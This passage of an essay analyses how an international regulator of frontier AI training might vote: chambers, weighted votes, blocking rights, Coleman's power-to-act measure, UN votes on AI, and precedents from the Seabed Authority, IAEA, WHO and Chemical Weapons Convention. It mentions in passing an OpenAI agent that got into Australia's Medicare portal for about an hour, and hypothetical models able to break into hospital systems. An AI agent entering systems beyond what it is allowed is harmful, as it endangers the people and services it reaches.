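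Suppose a regulator has 100 members. Five host frontier developers, ten make chips or the machines and materials for them, and 85 mainly use AI. Each group forms a chamber, and each state has one vote. The United States would qualify for two of the three chambers, so the charter would need another rule from the Seabed Authority, under which a state that fits several groups can represent only one. The table shows the smallest number of members in each chamber that could block a licence by themselves if all 100 vote.

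| Rule for a training licence | Developer states | Chip states | User states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members, without chambers | Not possible | Not possible | 34 |
| Two-thirds of all members, and no majority of any chamber against | 3 | 6 | 34 |
| A simple majority of all members, and no majority of any chamber against | 3 | 6 | 43 |
| Automatic approval unless two-thirds of all members and a majority of every chamber refuse | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

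Chambers add nothing to the user states' power under a two-thirds rule, for the same reason as in the Montreal Protocol. They help the developer and chip states, which would otherwise be too few to block anything. Guaranteeing weak states a minimum of power would require grouping states into chambers differently. For example, the 20 user states with the poorest defences against cyberattacks could form their own chamber, and 11 of them could then block a licence.

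The last row shows the Seabed Authority's rule for contracts, which would suit a developer very well. Three developer states could stop the other 97 members from refusing any licence that the experts had recommended. Anyone who proposes chambers on the seabed model should say which of its two rules they mean.

In the second and third versions, the same three developer states could block a limit on training compute, and training would then continue as before. A double majority might work better for limits. The charter could require 55 per cent of the member states, with 60 per cent of the members' population. If every UN member joined, the United States and China would have about 22 per cent of the population, so they couldn't block a limit without help. If the second majority counted computing power instead, the United States could block a limit alone if it hosted more than 40 per cent, which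 it very probably does. The Montreal Protocol began with a condition of this kind and dropped it after three years.

The charter could add the EU's clause, so that blocking a decision under the second majority would take at least four states. The founders' choice of criterion would then matter less, though a leading state that wanted its own veto would see this as a defect.

#### Seats and basic votes

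A council with reserved seats would need someone to decide which states are most advanced in AI. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board makes this decision for nuclear technology, and Iran has complained of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of some advanced states. In 1956 Egypt suggested that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. An AI regulator could apply this idea by asking independent experts to publish a ranking each year. The experts would still have to choose between models, chips and data centres as the measure. In 1988 an IAEA working group tested six formulas for dividing seats and concluded that no single factor was enough.

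One advantage of the IAEA's method for poorer regions is that it gives some of the technical seats to countries outside the leading group. It designates the most advanced state in each region that has no state in that group. India's delegate warned in 1956 that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation". When the first Board met in 1957, India had a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia. But an equivalent rule for AI would probably favour regional powers and do little for very small states such as Nauru.

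Basic votes could easily be adapted to a body that licenses dangerous technology, but the IMF's percentage would be far too low. Dividing 5.502 per cent of the votes among 193 states would give each less than 0.03 per cent. Raising the share to half would give each about 0.26 per cent, half of what it would have under equal voting. The remaining votes could follow whatever criteria the founders preferred. The basic votes would have to be a fixed share of the total from the start, or their share would shrink as the total grew, as happened with the IMF's original 250 votes per member.

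### Guarantees outside the vote

A state that expects to lose most votes may get more from rights it can use alone. Three seem especially useful in AI regulation: the right to demand a review, the right to receive reasons for decisions, and the right to refuse a model within its own territory.

Nauru's experience shows that a small state with the right to force an issue onto the agenda can make a body work on it, but can't make the members agree. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council of the International Seabed Authority to finish the necessary rules within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, which set the timetable for the whole Authority, but the Council missed the 2023 deadline. The foreword to the Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) still described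 the adoption of mining rules as work to be done.

The IAEA's General Conference can put matters to the Board and ask it for reports, but only by majority vote. An AI regulator could let a single affected state request a review of a licence. The state might show, for instance, that the developer had tested whether a model could attack American hospitals but not whether it could attack the older software that Kenyan hospitals use. Independent reviewers could then order further tests or send the licence back to the members for another vote.

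The charter would have to settle whether the developer can continue during a review. If every request stopped a training run, a hostile government could delay its rivals just by filing requests, but if training always continued, harm might occur before the review ended. A sensible compromise would let the reviewers suspend a licence only when they find credible evidence of a serious danger.

#### Reasons

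EU law requires binding acts to state their reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul an act whose reasons are inadequate. After the 2015 vote on asylum seekers, Hungary and Slovakia asked the Court to annul the decision. They lost in 2017, but their objections were judged by people who didn't depend on the majority that had outvoted them. A right to speak before the vote would not, alone, have given them that independent ruling.

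Reasons for an AI licence would be harder to publish. A full account of why a model can't help someone build a weapon might help someone build one, and test results can reveal a company's methods. The regulator could give the affected state a summary and let reviewers with security clearance read the rest.

#### Refusing a model at home

A right to refuse dangerous products has good precedents. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country can refuse imports of listed hazardous chemicals, and exporting countries must make their companies respect its decision. The EU went further in 2015 and let its member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops that the EU had authorised. Most of them soon did so for all or part of their territory. The members had argued for years about whether such crops were acceptable, and the new rule let them follow different policies.

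An AI charter could likewise let each state refuse the deployment of a licensed model on its territory. Most states can already pass such a ban, so the guarantee would be useful because other countries would help enforce it. The developer's host state could require the company to close accounts in the refusing country and stop taking payments from it. The members could also promise not to retaliate through trade, which would matter because in 2006 the WTO ruled against the EU over its delays in approving genetically modified crops and against several national bans.

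This right covers only what happens within a state's own borders. It wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agent out of Australia's Medicare portal, because the agent ran elsewhere and Australia had never allowed or refused its deployment. The right also does little against a model whose weights are already public. A poor country may depend so heavily on a foreign model for translation or medical advice that it can't realistically refuse the next version. States still need influence over the decision to license a model when its risks cross borders.

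Using any of these rights, like voting on licences, requires technical staff that many governments don't have. Poor members of the WTO similarly couldn't afford the lawyers to bring trade disputes. In 2001 a group of WTO members set up a legal advice centre in Geneva that charges developing countries reduced fees and gives much of its help to the poorest at little or no cost. A comparable office for AI would need engineers as well as lawyers, and funding that didn't depend on the states whose licences it was likely to challenge.

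## Would the leading AI states join and comply?

Even with a fair voting rule, a body would regulate almost nothing if the United States and China stayed out, because nearly all the largest training runs would continue. A body run by those two countries could stop those runs, but it would still need other governments' help, for example to let inspectors into data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Those governments might cooperate slowly or badly if they had no say in the rules.

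A state can also break a treaty it has joined or comply with one it hasn't. China belongs to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling under that convention on its claims in the South China Sea. The United States and China signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but neither ratified it. Even so, neither openly carried out a test explosion for more than 25 years.

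### How the two states have voted on AI

The UN General Assembly and its committees have voted on AI several times since 2024. None of the texts binds any state. The counts below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Text | Vote | Count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses of AI | First Committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | For or absent |
| Military uses of AI | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For or absent |
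| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Members of the scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, 12 February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Against | For |
| Russian-drafted text on AI governance | Second Committee, 24 November 2026 | 79–57–42 | Objected, and almost certainly voted against | For |

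The 2024 count comes from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the three from December 2025 come from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the two military texts dealing specifically with AI had passed the First Committee a month earlier by 166–5–5 and 115–8–44.

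#### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created its scientific panel by consensus, but the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the members. The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP quoted her as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", by which she meant bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it.

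China voted for the panel and asked it to make capacity-building a core issue and reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The United States and China again took opposite positions at the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly.

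#### The military texts

The United States voted for the text on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. According to Klare, its delegation said the later text risked creating a regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That text did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva.

The text on nuclear weapons calls for humans to keep control of the systems that command them, including any that use AI. Six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But a country can vote against a text and still accept its rule. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed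 the same principle for the United States and China.

#### The Russian text

In November 2026 Russia proposed a text that affirmed the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and supported the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and China voted for it, as did Brazil and India. According to Kommersant, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the text's supporters wanted a digital future that was not dictated by a few states and corporations. He also suggested that Western governments disliked its passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies.

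EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that those governments gave different reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

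Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47. The difference doesn't affect the result, because the committee counts only votes for and against. The text won 58 per cent of those, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. The General Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

Russia presented the text as a defence of developing countries, but only 79 states voted for it. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so more than 50 of them must have voted no, abstained or stayed away. On this evidence, the leading AI states have less reason to fear a permanent majority of developing countries than the Group's size suggests.

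### What the votes can predict

No text that China supported would bring inspectors into a Chinese data centre, so its votes are weak evidence that it would accept a regulator, especially one that could refuse it a licence. Its abstention on autonomous weapons also suggests that it is more cautious about rules for military technology than its general statements imply.

The American votes are stronger evidence, because a government that objects to an expert panel without powers seems unlikely to let the General Assembly's members license American training runs. But they are mainly evidence of the American attitude toward the UN. In the speech AP reports, the United States also offered to support "like-minded nations working together" on AI. It might join a body of its own design whose members were mostly allies, though such a body would have trouble attracting China.

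The change between 2024 and 2025 is another reason for caution. Negotiating a charter could take years, and an American government that rejected the first draft might have been replaced by the time the final one was ready. One president could also sign a treaty that the next abandons.

### Do voting rules affect compliance?

The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton collected the voting rules of well over 200 intergovernmental organisations and sorted them into unanimity, majority and weighted voting. Weighted voting was the least common. Its best-known users are bodies that handle money, such as development banks.

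Blake and Payton argue that founders have to balance control over decisions, the ability to respond to new problems, and members' later compliance. Unanimity protects each member's control and should help compliance, since no decision binds a state that opposed it, but it slows the body down. Majority rule is faster but gives outvoted states a reason to disobey. Weighted votes leave control with the large states, and small states may feel less obliged to cooperate as a result.

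These are reasons why a voting rule might affect compliance, but data on founders' choices can't show that it does. If members of bodies that require unanimity complied more often than members of bodies with majority voting, the cause might be the voting rule, or it might be that bodies requiring unanimity pass only decisions that require little of anyone. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument about treaties in general, suggesting that states often comply because many treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

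Research on the IMF has the same problem. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states that had formally promised not to restrict payments for current trade were more likely to keep those payments free. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the states that made the promise already differed from the others in ways that made them likely to comply. Once she allowed for this, the promise itself seemed to have much less effect.

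An experiment can separate the two explanations. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had students play a game in which each could gain by not cooperating with a partner. The students voted on whether to fine anyone who did this. A computer then randomly either followed their vote or ignored it and imposed an outcome. The fine increased cooperation more when the students had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even among students who had voted the same way. So having a say can itself make people more cooperative. But the students were individuals playing for small sums, and governments with billions at stake may not behave the same way.

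#### Outvoted states

The EU's 2015 decision to relocate asylum seekers shows that a state's vote can be a poor predictor of whether it complies. Of the four outvoted states, Hungary took nobody and the Czech Republic and Slovakia took fewer than 20 people each, but Romania took more than 700. Poland voted yes but took nobody, because a new government came to power a few weeks after the vote. In 2020, more than two years after the relocation scheme ended, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law.

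Whaling is closer to frontier AI because only a few states have the industry. Each member of the International Whaling Commission has one vote, and binding changes need three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. The Commission's treaty lets members exempt themselves by objecting. Norway did so and still hunts whales. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to reduce Japanese access to American fishing grounds. Japan then hunted under an exception for scientific research until 2019, when it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

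Worldwide catches still fell steeply after the vote, so giving members equal votes didn't make the Commission useless. But in Japan's case the majority needed a powerful state to use its influence outside the voting rule. No country has comparable influence over the United States in AI, though those that supply its chips and chipmaking machines have some.

#### Outsiders who obey

A club of rich states can also win compliance from countries that have no vote in it. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has only about 40 members. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with those countries. In 2000 it listed Nauru, where hundreds of shell banks had registered, and in 2001 it called for countermeasures. Nauru abolished its offshore banks and came off the list in 2005.

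But it is easier to check whether a country has changed its law than whether it enforces it. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had adopted its standards satisfactorily, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many still did poorly at putting them into practice. A frontier AI body could likewise get 150 countries to pass a law against chip smuggling and then find that few had trained anyone to recognise a restricted chip.

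### The United States and the Seabed Authority

The United States has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority for more than 30 years. The history supports only part of the explanation that it did so because the Authority has no weighted voting. If that explanation were right, it would be a serious warning against equal votes in an AI regulator.

In April 1982, 130 states voted for the Law of the Sea Convention. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against, and 17 states abstained. Most of the Convention deals with subjects such as shipping and fishing, and President Reagan accepted nearly all of it. His objections were to the part on seabed mining. He wanted the rules to:

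- allow mining to develop without limits on production
- guarantee American companies access to the minerals
- give the United States a role in decisions that reflected its interests and its financial contribution
- prevent amendments from binding the United States without its consent
- avoid setting bad precedents for other international organisations
- stand a chance in the US Senate, which meant removing the duty to transfer mining technology and any share of the proceeds for national liberation movements

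Voting was therefore one of several complaints. The United States found the rule on amendments particularly hard to accept. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, the members could start to review the whole system. If they couldn't agree within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt changes that would eventually bind everyone.

#### The 1994 changes

The 1994 Agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the rule that amendments made after a review were automatically binding. It reserved a seat on the Council for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States. It also created a Finance Committee that decides important questions by consensus and reserves seats for the five largest contributors until the Authority can cover its own costs. Had the United States joined, it could have used its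 seat on the committee to block a budget.

The drafters protected the United States through reserved seats, the Council's chambers and consensus on financial decisions, while each state kept a single, unweighted vote. President Clinton's government considered the problems solved and signed the Agreement in July 1994. Germany joined the Convention later that year, Japan and France in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 1997. Germany and the United Kingdom had both refused to sign the original version.

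#### Thirty-four senators

American membership then depended on the Senate, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the Convention by 19 to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012 the government tried again, with support from the Navy and the US Chamber of Commerce, but 34 senators said they would vote no, exactly enough to defeat it.

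Some opponents still disliked the Authority's decision-making, but they also objected to compulsory dispute settlement and to the royalties the United States would owe on oil and gas from the outer part of its continental shelf. Many thought the country already enjoyed the Convention's benefits without joining, because other states treated most of its rules as binding on everyone. Extra votes in the Authority would not have addressed any of these other objections.

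The lack of weighted voting was therefore at most a small part of the reason after 1994. The United States insisted on protection against majorities and got it by other means, but this wasn't enough to win over a third of the Senate. Supporters of an AI regulator should expect the same obstacle, since a treaty that satisfied the president could still fail over a clause unrelated to voting.

Staying out of the International Seabed Authority has left the United States free to act alone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. Within a week, a Canadian company applied through its American subsidiary. If the United States stayed out of an AI regulator, it could similarly go on licensing training runs under its own law, and developers could do the training inside the country.

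### A treaty that both states joined

The United States and China have both accepted equal votes in a body with binding powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each of the 41 members of the Executive Council has one vote, most decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. The convention's inspectors visit private chemical plants in both countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, so the treaty would take effect with or without the United States. A state outside it would have no seat on the first Executive Council, and its companies would later lose the right to trade certain chemicals with members. American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, and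 China ratified it the next day.

The United States attached conditions when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty allows no reservations to its main articles. US law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The US might attach similar conditions to an AI treaty. A president could then keep inspectors out of the data centre training the most capable model, which is the one they would most need to see.

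The comparison is also limited because a state can accept equal votes much more easily when the majority wants what it has already chosen. Congress had decided in 1985 to destroy most of America's chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do what the United States was already doing. In AI, the American government opposes restraint. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there, according to CNews.

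### What could change the answer

#### Access to chips and models

Belfield's plan would reserve advanced chips for states that comply with safeguards. It would work in the same way as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members kept a market that non-members lost. This would be a strong incentive for India or the United Arab Emirates, which want more computing power than they can produce themselves. It would do little to attract the United States, which already has the chips and helps decide who else gets them.

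China would value the offer more, because American, Japanese and Dutch export controls limit what it can buy. But those governments introduced the controls partly to slow China's progress in AI. They would have to trust the body's inspections before they relaxed them, and China would have to accept the inspections before it received any chips. A charter could split the exchange into small steps, with some chips delivered after the first successful inspections and more after later ones, but any delay would still give each side a reason to suspect the other.

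Access to models is a weaker incentive, since companies have already published the weights of many capable ones. A leading state could also use either incentive to buy votes.

#### An agreement between the United States and China

The two leading states could settle the main terms first and then invite everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, submitting identical drafts in August 1967. Other states strengthened the terms on peaceful nuclear energy and added a promise to negotiate on disarmament, but they couldn't change the basic division between the five states that could keep nuclear weapons and all the others.

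Nearly every state eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a treaty that two powers designed can win wide support. But France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which all now have nuclear weapons, never joined. India objected to the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In AI, the states most likely to stay out of a similar arrangement would be those that hoped to build their own frontier systems, and their refusal would do the most damage.

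The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could in principle lead to a joint draft. Other governments would have the most influence before the two countries presented it, because those governments could still make their cooperation on chips and data centres conditional on a guaranteed say. Once the two countries had agreed on the full text, each could refuse a change by saying that the other might withdraw.

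#### Admission in stages

A charter also has to say which states, or how many, must ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states it names, including the United States and China. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 states, so no single government could hold it up. An AI treaty with that rule could take effect quickly, but at first it might have no members that train frontier models.

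As a compromise, the Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, but they had to come from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it regulated. An AI charter could similarly let its rules on deployment and incident reports take effect with any 40 members, but delay its limits on training until the members hosted a certain share of the world's AI computing power.

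That share would determine which states could prevent the limits from taking effect by staying out. If it were 90 per cent, any state with more than 10 per cent of the computing power could do so. If it were 60 per cent, only a state with more than 40 per cent could, and probably only the United States has that much. A lower figure would let the limits take effect without the United States, but they would then not cover most frontier training.

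States that joined later would also find the rules already written. They would be protected only if the founders had provided for newcomers' votes in the first agreement. Intelsat's founders addressed newcomers' votes in advance, but only by capping them.

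## Can a body with guaranteed minimums decide quickly enough?

A rule that protects states from bad decisions also makes good decisions harder to reach. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the main voting systems unsatisfactory. They attribute this to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that lets members decide efficiently and also protects their legitimate interests, not to the great powers or the weakness of international law.

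Forethought's survey of voting rules describes a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and side payments needed to get enough states to agree. Exploitation costs are the losses that a majority can impose on the states it outvotes. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

Suppose ten states vote on a programme of inspections. Nine would gain 1 unit each, and the tenth would lose 20 because the inspectors would learn its companies' secrets. A simple majority would pass the programme even though the total loss is more than twice the total gain, while a unanimity rule would stop it. Now suppose the nine would gain 10 each and the tenth would lose 5. Under unanimity, the nine would have to compensate the tenth to pass the programme. Any of the nine could also hold out for a payment of its own, even though it would gain from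 the programme without one.

Posner and Sykes predict that groups of similar states will choose lower voting thresholds, since their members have less to fear from one another. The members of a frontier AI body would differ enormously in what they could gain or lose, which would probably lead many of them to insist on high thresholds, even for urgent decisions.

Their own solution is quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they want. One vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100, so a state would buy many votes only when it cared strongly about the result. They concede that the idea may be too new or unusual to adopt soon. Paying with money would also favour the United States over Kenya. An equal yearly budget of voting credits would avoid that, but it would do little for a state that had spent its credits before an emergency.

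### Blocking power, seats and hearings

Guaranteeing a group of states the power to block proposals makes decisions harder to reach, because each proposal then needs that group's agreement. Reserving a seat for the group need not have this effect. On a 15-member council that decides by simple majority, a proposal needs eight votes whether Kenya or Germany holds the fifteenth seat. But if the founders add new seats instead of reserving existing ones, a majority requires more votes, so a proposal's supporters have to persuade more governments.

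A charter can limit how long a right to be heard delays a decision, but it cannot specify in advance how long a blocking group will hold out. The charter could, for example, give affected states 48 hours to send written objections to a licence and the regulator another 48 hours to answer them.

#### Coleman's measure

The sociologist James Coleman devised a measure of how easily a body can act. *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (Leech, 2002) defines this measure, the power to act, as the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that pass a proposal. A body with *n* members has 2ⁿ combinations, so if *w* of them pass a proposal, its power to act is *w* / 2ⁿ.

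The five-state agency from earlier, where A has 40 votes, B has 30, and C, D and E have 10 each, has 32 combinations.

| Rule | Combinations that pass | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, any three states | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Weighted votes, at least 51 | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| At least 51 weighted votes from at least three states | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| At least 51 weighted votes, but any two of C, D and E can block | 9 of 32 | 28% |
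| At least three states, including A and B | 7 of 32 | 22% |
| Unanimity | 1 of 32 | 3% |

With equal votes, 16 combinations pass, of which ten have exactly three states in favour, five have four and one has all five. With weighted votes, only 13 pass, because six combinations split the votes 50–50 and fall short of the required 51, while the other 26 divide evenly between passing and failing.

The third rule helps the small states with little effect on the agency's ability to decide. It raises C's voting power by removing only one winning combination, the one in which A and B decide alone. Letting any two small states block a decision removes four. In those four, A and B vote yes with at most one small state, so the agency loses only decisions in which the two large states would have overridden two or three of the small ones. Members who wanted the floor would see blocking those decisions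 as a benefit.

Vetoes for A and B leave the agency even less able to act than the small states' floor does. Critics who say that guarantees for weak states would paralyse a regulator should therefore ask whether the guarantees that the United States and China would probably demand would do the same. But small states' guarantees can easily become the greater obstacle, because only three combinations would pass if C, D and E could each block a decision alone.

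#### Two real councils

In the Council of the EU, 13.2 per cent of the possible combinations of countries can pass a proposal under the double majority of states and population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) recalculates this figure and each country's share of power for a wide range of thresholds. The figure could rise to 20.8 per cent without changing any country's share of power by more than 3.5 per cent of its current level. But every rule that raises it puts either most of the countries or most of the population at a disadvantage.

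They also tested a reform that a Franco-German working group proposed in 2023, which would require 60 per cent of the states and 60 per cent of the population. The reform would substantially reduce the number of combinations of states that could pass a law, because a law would need 17 states instead of 15, even though the population threshold would fall from 65 per cent.

The UN Security Council scores much lower. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the original Council was "nearly immobilized" and that adding members made it worse. The original 11 members needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes passed a resolution, or 2.8 per cent. For the present 15 members, the share is 2.6 per cent.

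#### Why these shares are not forecasts

The Security Council nevertheless adopts more than 40 resolutions in a typical year. Coleman's measure, like Banzhaf's, treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and Coleman warned that it can contribute to a prediction of what members will do but can't be the basis for one.

Governments often agree, as Petróczy and Csató note, and they usually rewrite or drop proposals that would fail. Lockwood Payton (2010) points out that many organisations have a formal voting rule but often decide by consensus. The WTO's rules, for instance, allow a simple majority to settle many questions, but its members hardly ever vote.

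Coleman's measure treats each vote as a coin toss, which is very different from how states vote in a large body. If 193 states voted by coin toss, a proposal would win two-thirds of them about once in 600,000 attempts, but the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in December 2025 won 167 votes. The measure is useful for comparing two rules for the same members, but it can't show that a regulator would reach a decision in a week. A higher figure also isn't always better. Petróczy and Csató suggest that decisions may be less stable when many different coalitions can win, because the next coalition can undo what the last one did.

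### A survey of delegates

Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed about 1,000 government delegates to about 50 international organisations. According to Forethought's summary, the delegates rated their own organisation's legitimacy and ability to solve problems on a graded (Likert) scale.

Delegates rated problem-solving lower in organisations that decide by consensus. They rated both legitimacy and problem-solving higher where members deliberate, which broadly means trying to persuade one another with reasons instead of trading threats and favours. Greater secretariat autonomy was associated with better problem-solving, and access for non-state groups was associated with greater legitimacy. Regional organisations were rated higher than global ones on both measures, which is discouraging for a worldwide AI regulator.

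These results fit the distinction between kinds of floor. A duty to hear affected states and answer their objections might improve deliberation without giving anyone a veto, while a consensus rule gives every member a veto. But the survey measured opinions, not how long decisions took. Delegates may think well of the organisation they work in, and states may choose consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve under any rule. The findings make guaranteed hearings look more attractive than guaranteed vetoes, but they don't show that changing an organisation's rule would make it work better.

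### What happens when members can't agree

Like a veto, small states' power to block decisions can protect them if developers must wait for the body's approval, but it can leave them exposed if developers may proceed until the body acts.

Leech discusses Coleman's example of farmers who own land along a stream. Any farmer can decide alone to pollute it, while stopping the pollution would probably take a majority. Frontier training is similar today. One company can start a run by itself, but states that wanted to stop it from outside would first have to agree among themselves.

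Suppose the five-state agency uses weighted votes and lets any two of C, D and E block a decision. Developers may train whatever they like until the agency forbids it. Testers report that a new model could break into hospital computers, and A, B and C, which hold 80 of the 100 votes, vote to halt training. D and E host the data centres and earn money from the training run, so they vote against the halt and block it. The blocking rule, which the founders wrote to protect states like C, lets the training continue and leaves C's hospitals in danger.

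Now suppose every large run needs a licence. The developer applies, and A, B and E vote in favour, again with 80 votes. C and D vote no because the developer hasn't tested the model against the older software in their hospitals. The two small states block the licence, so the run can't start until the developer does the tests or persuades one of them.

The same nine of the 32 combinations pass a decision in both cases. In the other 23, training goes ahead in the first case and waits in the second, so blocking power favours developers in the first and caution in the second. But caution about new models isn't always safer. If the blocked model would have helped hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their own software, C and D would have left E's patients exposed to attacks that use older models.

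The default also changes how useful a veto is to a leading state. In 1943 the British economist John Maynard Keynes criticised the American plan to require four-fifths of the votes for major IMF decisions. According to Leech, Keynes argued that the rule would limit the United States' power to make changes as much as it increased its power to stop them. Leech's calculations for the later IMF support this: at a threshold of 85 per cent, the United States can block a decision but has almost no power to get one passed. Having little power to pass decisions would matter little to a leading AI state if its companies were free to train by default, but a great deal if they needed licences.

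### Acting before everyone agrees

OpenAI's agent was inside Australia's Medicare portal for about an hour, so even a well-designed council would have met too late to prevent the breach. A quick halt is more useful for preventing the next attack or stopping a run that tests have shown to be dangerous. International organisations have used at least four methods to act before their members fully agree, and each reduces certain states' influence.

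#### Emergency powers for a secretariat

The World Health Organization's Director-General can declare an international health emergency without a vote of the members. He must consult the state where the outbreak began, but if the two don't agree within 48 hours, he can take the question to a committee of experts and then decide. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, although nine committee members had advised against it and six had supported it. The recommendations that follow a declaration expire after three months unless he extends them, and the committee later reviews the emergency.

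The state with the outbreak loses the most influence, since it can delay a declaration but not prevent one. In an AI body, this would be the state that hosts the developer. Until the review, the other members also lose their vote, including any blocking power the charter guarantees them.

One person can also be slow. In January 2020, with his committee divided over the new coronavirus, Tedros waited another week before declaring an emergency. Governments can also ignore the WHO's recommendations, but an AI halt would have to bind the developer. A binding power needs stricter review by someone other than the official who used it, such as the Council vote that the draft treaty on superintelligence requires after 30 days.

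#### Decisions that lapse unless members confirm them

An expiry date makes an urgent decision easier to accept, because nobody has to agree to it forever. But it also lets any member that can block the renewal end the decision. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes under a mandate that the Security Council had to renew every year. In March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions themselves have no expiry date, so Russia couldn't end them in the same way.

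South Korea, then an elected member of the Council, lost influence because its vote could not keep the monitoring going. An affected state would be in the same position if an AI halt lapsed after 30 days and the developer's host could block its renewal, since the host could simply wait for the halt to expire. If licences lapsed instead, the host would have to win a new vote each time to renew them. A charter that limits both to a fixed period needs to specify whether a halt stays in force if it reaches its expiry date before the members have voted. Keeping it in force until the vote would protect affected states, but it would also let anyone who could delay the vote prolong the halt.

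#### Objection periods

Members can also treat silence as consent. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the parties used this method to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

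Governments with few experts lose influence under this method. If Nauru has nobody to read a technical amendment before the deadline, its silence counts as support. The large shipping states keep a second way to block an amendment. An objecting state can also stay outside the new rule, which an AI regulator could hardly allow for a limit on training.

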